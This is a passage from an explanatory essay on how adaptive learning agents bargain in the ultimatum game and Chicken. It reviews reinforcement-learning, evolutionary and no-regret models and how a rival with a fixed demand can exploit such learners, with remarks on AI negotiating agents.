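A further test compared messages about mutual benefit with messages that put the sender first. The effect depended on the sender's previous move. For Gemma, the difference between the two was 12 points in one direction after a cooperative move and 24 points in the other after an uncooperative one. These small models evidently responded to a message differently depending on the sender's recent behaviour, so announcing a hard line just after backing down would not have the same effect as announcing it just after holding firm.

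## What adaptive learners do in the ultimatum game

An adaptive learner repeats actions that have earned high payoffs and gradually drops those that haven't, without reasoning about its rival. It has no concept of committing first, so it has no reason to race. The ultimatum game is a useful test of such learners because a commitment would push the result to an extreme. When the players divide 100 units, the responder gets 1 if the proposer commits first and 99 if the responder does. When both players are adaptive learners, the result often falls between these extremes.

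### Which side learns faster

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied a simple learner that keeps a number, called a propensity, for each of its strategies. It chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to its propensity, then adds what it earns in the round to the propensity of the strategy it used. In their version of the ultimatum game, the players divide 10 units. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 for itself, and the responder sets the largest demand it will accept.

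If all nine options are equally likely on both sides at the start, a proposer that demands 9 succeeds one time in nine and earns 1 on average, nearly two-thirds less than the 2.78 it would earn by demanding 5. A responder that refuses only a demand of 9 earns 4.89 on average, about 2% less than the 5 it would earn by accepting everything.

Proposers therefore learn to avoid extreme demands before responders learn to accept them. Responders then rarely face such demands, so they have even less reason to start accepting them.

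Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds each, starting from random propensities. In one version, learners permanently dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. In another, they kept every strategy, credited 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, and shrank all propensities by 0.1% each round, so they slowly forgot the past. The table shows how many simulations ended with each demand as the most common.

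| Proposer's usual demand (out of 10) | Learners that drop rare strategies | Learners that experiment and forget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 17 | 80 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 |

In the first version, the usual demand left the responder at least 4 units in 59 of the 100 simulations. Some pairs settled on a split that theory would not predict and a self-interested player would not choose. In one simulation, the proposer always demanded 7 although the responder would have accepted 8, because the proposer had stopped trying 8 long before.

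Learners that forget do move towards the textbook result. Roth and Erev continued five simulations to a million rounds, and in each one the proposer ended up demanding 9. But a committed proposer would have got 9 in the first round, and few real bargaining relationships last a million rounds.

They compared the learners with people in four countries, who played ten rounds with a new partner each time. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was half the money. By the tenth, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 60% in Israel and was split between 55% and 60% in Japan. Simulations that began with each country's early choices diverged in a similar way. The usual demand in the Israeli simulations typically rose from half to 60% within about four rounds, while in most of the Slovenian ones it stayed at half for 1,000 rounds.

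The slowness comes from the ultimatum game rather than from the learning rule. In a market game, where several buyers bid for one item, the same rule quickly reached the extreme prediction that the seller gets almost everything, and so did people. In the ultimatum game, a learner's starting habits can last a very long time. An AI agent that has learned from human writing to split evenly might keep doing so through thousands of negotiations, even if each refusal loses it money.

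### Noise and starting points

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, found something similar in large populations dividing 40 units. Each proposer has an offer and each responder has a minimum. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average, and a few agents take up a strategy at random because they have confused the game with another one. If *x* is the share of proposers making a particular offer, it changes at the rate

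(1 − δ) × *x* × (payoff from that offer − average payoff) + δ × (1/40 − *x*)

where δ is the level of noise. Responders follow the same rule with their own noise level. The next table shows the usual offer once the populations had settled, after starting with all strategies equally common.

| Noise among proposers | Responders' noise 10% | Responders' noise 1% | Responders' noise 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
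| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 |

An offer of 9 survives because some responders would refuse less. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31. Offering 8 would leave it 32, but it would earn less on average if more than one responder in 32 refused. Offering 1 would leave it 39, and the threshold rises to about 21%. Once almost nobody offers less than 9, responders who would refuse less lose almost nothing, and random newcomers can keep the number of refusers high enough to make lower offers unprofitable. If proposers are much noisier than responders, low offers keep arriving, refusers keep losing money, and the minimum offers that responders accept fall.

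Gale and colleagues expected responders to be noisier than proposers because responders have less at stake, and people take less care over small sums. When the offer is 9, a proposer's best and worst choices differ by 31 units, and a responder's differ by only 9. They tried 16 settings in which noise fell as the stakes rose, and the usual offer was 9 in all of them.

Starting points mattered here too. When every responder began with the same minimum, between 1 and 9, the offer generally settled at that minimum. With higher starting minimums, it mostly settled at 10. So responders that happened to start with a high minimum could get up to a quarter of the total without committing to anything.

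If the first offers were below the responders' minimums, the two populations began by adjusting towards each other, which Gale and colleagues described as a race. It works in the opposite way to a commitment race, because the side that adjusts faster gives up more. They also cautioned against giving much weight to the figure of just over 20%, because a different kind of noise would produce a different figure.

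### Where the refusals come from

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argued that this result depends mainly on the kind of noise. A newcomer that picks its minimum at random from 1 to 40 picks 20.5 on average. If everyone else has a minimum near 1, newcomers almost always raise the average, whatever the payoffs are. When they changed the model so that a newcomer's strategy was only a small step up or down from an existing one, most of this effect disappeared, and the model then needed much higher rates of random change to produce the same offers.

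They also compared the models with laboratory data. If refusing never brings any benefit, a lower minimum always does at least as well as a higher one, so low minimums should be the most common. But in pooled results from eight studies, more people set a minimum between 25% and 50% of the money than below 25%. People also don't seem to be selfish responders who make mistakes. A selfish responder would be indifferent to an offer of nothing and should accept it about half the time, but people accepted such offers significantly less often.

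Akdeniz and van Veelen favour commitment as the explanation. In their model, which builds on earlier work by Martin Nowak and colleagues, a proposer sometimes sees the minimum a responder will accept before making an offer. Being ready to refuse low offers can then benefit the responder, because a proposer who sees a high minimum will offer more. The taste for punishing unfair offers described earlier can benefit responders for the same reason.

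A simple case shows how insisting on a high minimum could spread. Suppose proposers offer a responder exactly its minimum when they can see it, and 20 out of 100 when they can't. A responder who insists on 40 gets 40 when proposers see its minimum and nothing when they don't. One who accepts anything gets 1 when they see its minimum and 20 when they don't. Insisting is better on average if proposers see the minimum more than about 34% of the time. Once more than a quarter of responders insist on 40, proposers who can't see the minimum also do better to offer 40, so a responder who insists gets 40 whether or not proposers see its minimum.

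If proposers always saw the minimum offer a responder would accept, responders would have the advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that responders would ever get more than half, because the rules of the game make it easier for proposers to commit.

Their criticism is about why people refuse unfair offers, and it may have less force for software. Many reinforcement learners explore by occasionally picking any available action with equal probability, which is the kind of noise that raises the minimum offers they accept. For those learners, the bias is a real feature of their behavior. A language model that explores by varying its usual answers is probably closer to the version with small steps, so its minimum would rise less.

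### Learners that value later rounds

None of these learners gives any weight to the future, so none of them can discover that refusing today may bring a better offer tomorrow. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, used Q-learning, a standard method that can. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

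new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (payoff + γ × highest *Q* in the next situation)

The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ is the discount factor. Two players took turns as proposer and responder, dividing 1 unit. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder set one of these as the minimum they would accept. Both players knew what each had done in the previous round, and they chose at random 1% of the time.

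After 100 million rounds, players with a low learning rate (such as 0.1) and a high discount factor (such as 0.9) mostly split the money evenly. Players that were short-sighted or quickly forgot the past mostly settled on 0.3 for the responder. Offers and minimums of 0.8 almost disappeared, though players that were both short-sighted and quick to forget still sometimes offered that much.

A rough calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose refusing a low offer *l* once is enough to make the proposer offer 0.5 ever after. The responder loses *l* now and gains 0.5 − *l* in each later round. With a discount factor of γ, those gains are worth (0.5 − *l*)γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is worthwhile if γ is above 2*l*. An offer of 0.1 is therefore worth refusing if γ is above 0.2, but an offer of 0.45 is worth refusing only if γ is above 0.9.

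The simulations fit this pattern. With a discount factor of 0.9, players almost always split evenly when the low option was 0.1. They did so about 80% of the time when it was 0.25 and about half the time when it was 0.45.

The learners don't do this calculation, and they can miss the benefit. Zheng and colleagues found that the players first abandoned combinations that led to no deal. After that, a responder receiving a low split would occasionally try insisting on 0.5. Sometimes the proposer raised its offer and the even split lasted, but other times the deal failed and the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

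An even split could also break down early in learning. A responder receiving 0.5 lost nothing by lowering its minimum to 0.3, but the proposer might then discover that it could offer less. Once both players' strategies had settled, trying a different move once rarely changed them. Two pairs of learners with identical settings could therefore end up with different splits because of what they happened to try first.

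The main result also held when players kept the same role throughout, and in a row of 50 players who each bargained with their neighbours. But a responder that had irrevocably fixed its minimum at 0.8 would have done better than any of these learners, since a proposer gains more by keeping 0.2 than by getting nothing. The learning responders stopped demanding 0.8 before proposers had learned to offer it. Because 0.5 was the only option between low and high, it is unclear whether learners with more options in that range would settle on an exactly equal split.

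*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of learners on a two-dimensional grid. Each learner raised, lowered or kept its current offer and the minimum it would accept, instead of choosing between fixed amounts. Fairer splits again appeared when the learners retained past experience and gave weight to later rewards. The review adds that other learning rules might produce the same behaviour, so these results don't show that people bargain like Q-learners.

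*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies evolving strategies instead of Q-learners, in a game that allows only a low split or an equal one. In single encounters, only the low split was stable. Repeated encounters allowed equal splits to survive. If the expected number of rounds was below a critical value, fairness came from proposers and responders that each copied the other's last move. Above that value, it came from pairs in which only the proposer adapted, matching the last demand of a responder that always demanded half.

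### Holding still against a learner

The result is very different when one side doesn't learn. Suppose the proposer always demands 9, and the responder uses the basic version of Roth and Erev's rule, starting with nine equally likely strategies. Only one of those strategies accepts the demand, so only that one ever earns anything. The responder takes about 120 rounds on average to start accepting 90% of the time. When both sides learned, most proposers had stopped demanding 9 and hadn't gone back to it after 100,000 rounds.

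Conversely, if the responder never accepts a demand above 1, a learning proposer comes to demand 1 just as quickly. Two learners using the same rule reach a moderate split, but in these cases, where only one player learns, the other gets nine-tenths of the total.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved a much more general result. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always using its best single action against the same moves by its rival. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero, and many standard learning algorithms have this property. Under mild assumptions, a rival who knows the payoffs can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any such learner. The rival only has to keep playing the strategy it would most like to be committed to, adjusted slightly so that the learner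 has a clear best reply.

In Chicken, the rival dares every time. Whenever the learner also dares, it gets −10 instead of 1, which adds 11 to its regret. It can't keep doing this in a constant share of the rounds, so crashes become rarer and the rival's average payoff approaches 4. This resembles the earlier result about a patient player with a reputation, except that the learner needs no beliefs about its opponent's type.

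The general proof excludes games in which the learner has a weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and may be worse. Refusing a positive offer is such an action, but a direct argument works for the ultimatum game. If the proposer offers 1 unit out of 100 in every round, each refusal adds 1 to the responder's regret. The share of offers that a no-regret responder refuses must therefore shrink towards zero, and the proposer's average payoff approaches 99. A responder that accepts only offers of at least 99 does equally well against a no-regret proposer.

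This may take a long time, because small offers provide only a weak incentive. As an illustration, let the responder's regret after *T* rounds be at most 10√*T* units. A proposer with a fixed offer can then count on at least the following averages:

| Fixed offer (out of 100) | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| 20 | 79.6 | 80.0 |

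Over 10,000 rounds, offering 5 guarantees the proposer more than offering 1. Roth and Erev's responders learned slowly for the same reason, but a proposer that never changes its offer can wait for them to learn.

A no-regret learner is vulnerable because regret is calculated from the offers the rival actually made, without accounting for the possibility that a tougher responder would have received different ones. A policy of refusing unfair offers some of the time, like Yudkowsky's, might earn a responder more by changing what proposers offer. But with the offer held fixed, every refusal counts as a mistake, so a no-regret learner can't keep such a policy up.

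Some learners can lose even more. Many popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. If an action has fallen 1,000 units behind, the learner will keep avoiding it long after it becomes the better choice. A rival can first shape these totals and then profit from the delay. Deng and colleagues showed that in some games this earns the rival more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. The rival can't do so if the learner has only two actions, as in Chicken.

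A stronger kind of learner, called a no-swap-regret learner, limits what a rival can gain. For each action it uses, it makes sure that no other action would have done noticeably better over the rounds in which it used that one. Each action is therefore close to a best reply to how the rival played in those rounds, so the rival can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff. In the ultimatum game, however, the proposer's Stackelberg payoff is at least 99 of the 100 units.

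Working out how to exploit a learner beyond the Stackelberg payoff can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, on the standard assumption that P and NP are different, any efficient algorithm for planning against a broad class of mean-based learners will, in some games, fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, even if it knows exactly how the learner works. Earlier papers had shown this for particular learning rules. The hard cases are specially constructed games with many actions, so the proof gives little assurance that exploitation is hard in a game as simple as Chicken.

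It offers no protection against a rival that keeps its demand fixed, because doing so takes no planning or knowledge of the learning rule. A company could fix its agent's demand while its competitors' agents go on learning. This could also happen by accident, if a model with fixed weights and a habit of ignoring counteroffers met an agent that was still adapting. Two adaptive learners won't race, but each of their owners would gain by being the only one to switch learning off. If both owners do so and fix demands of 99, their agents will never make a deal.
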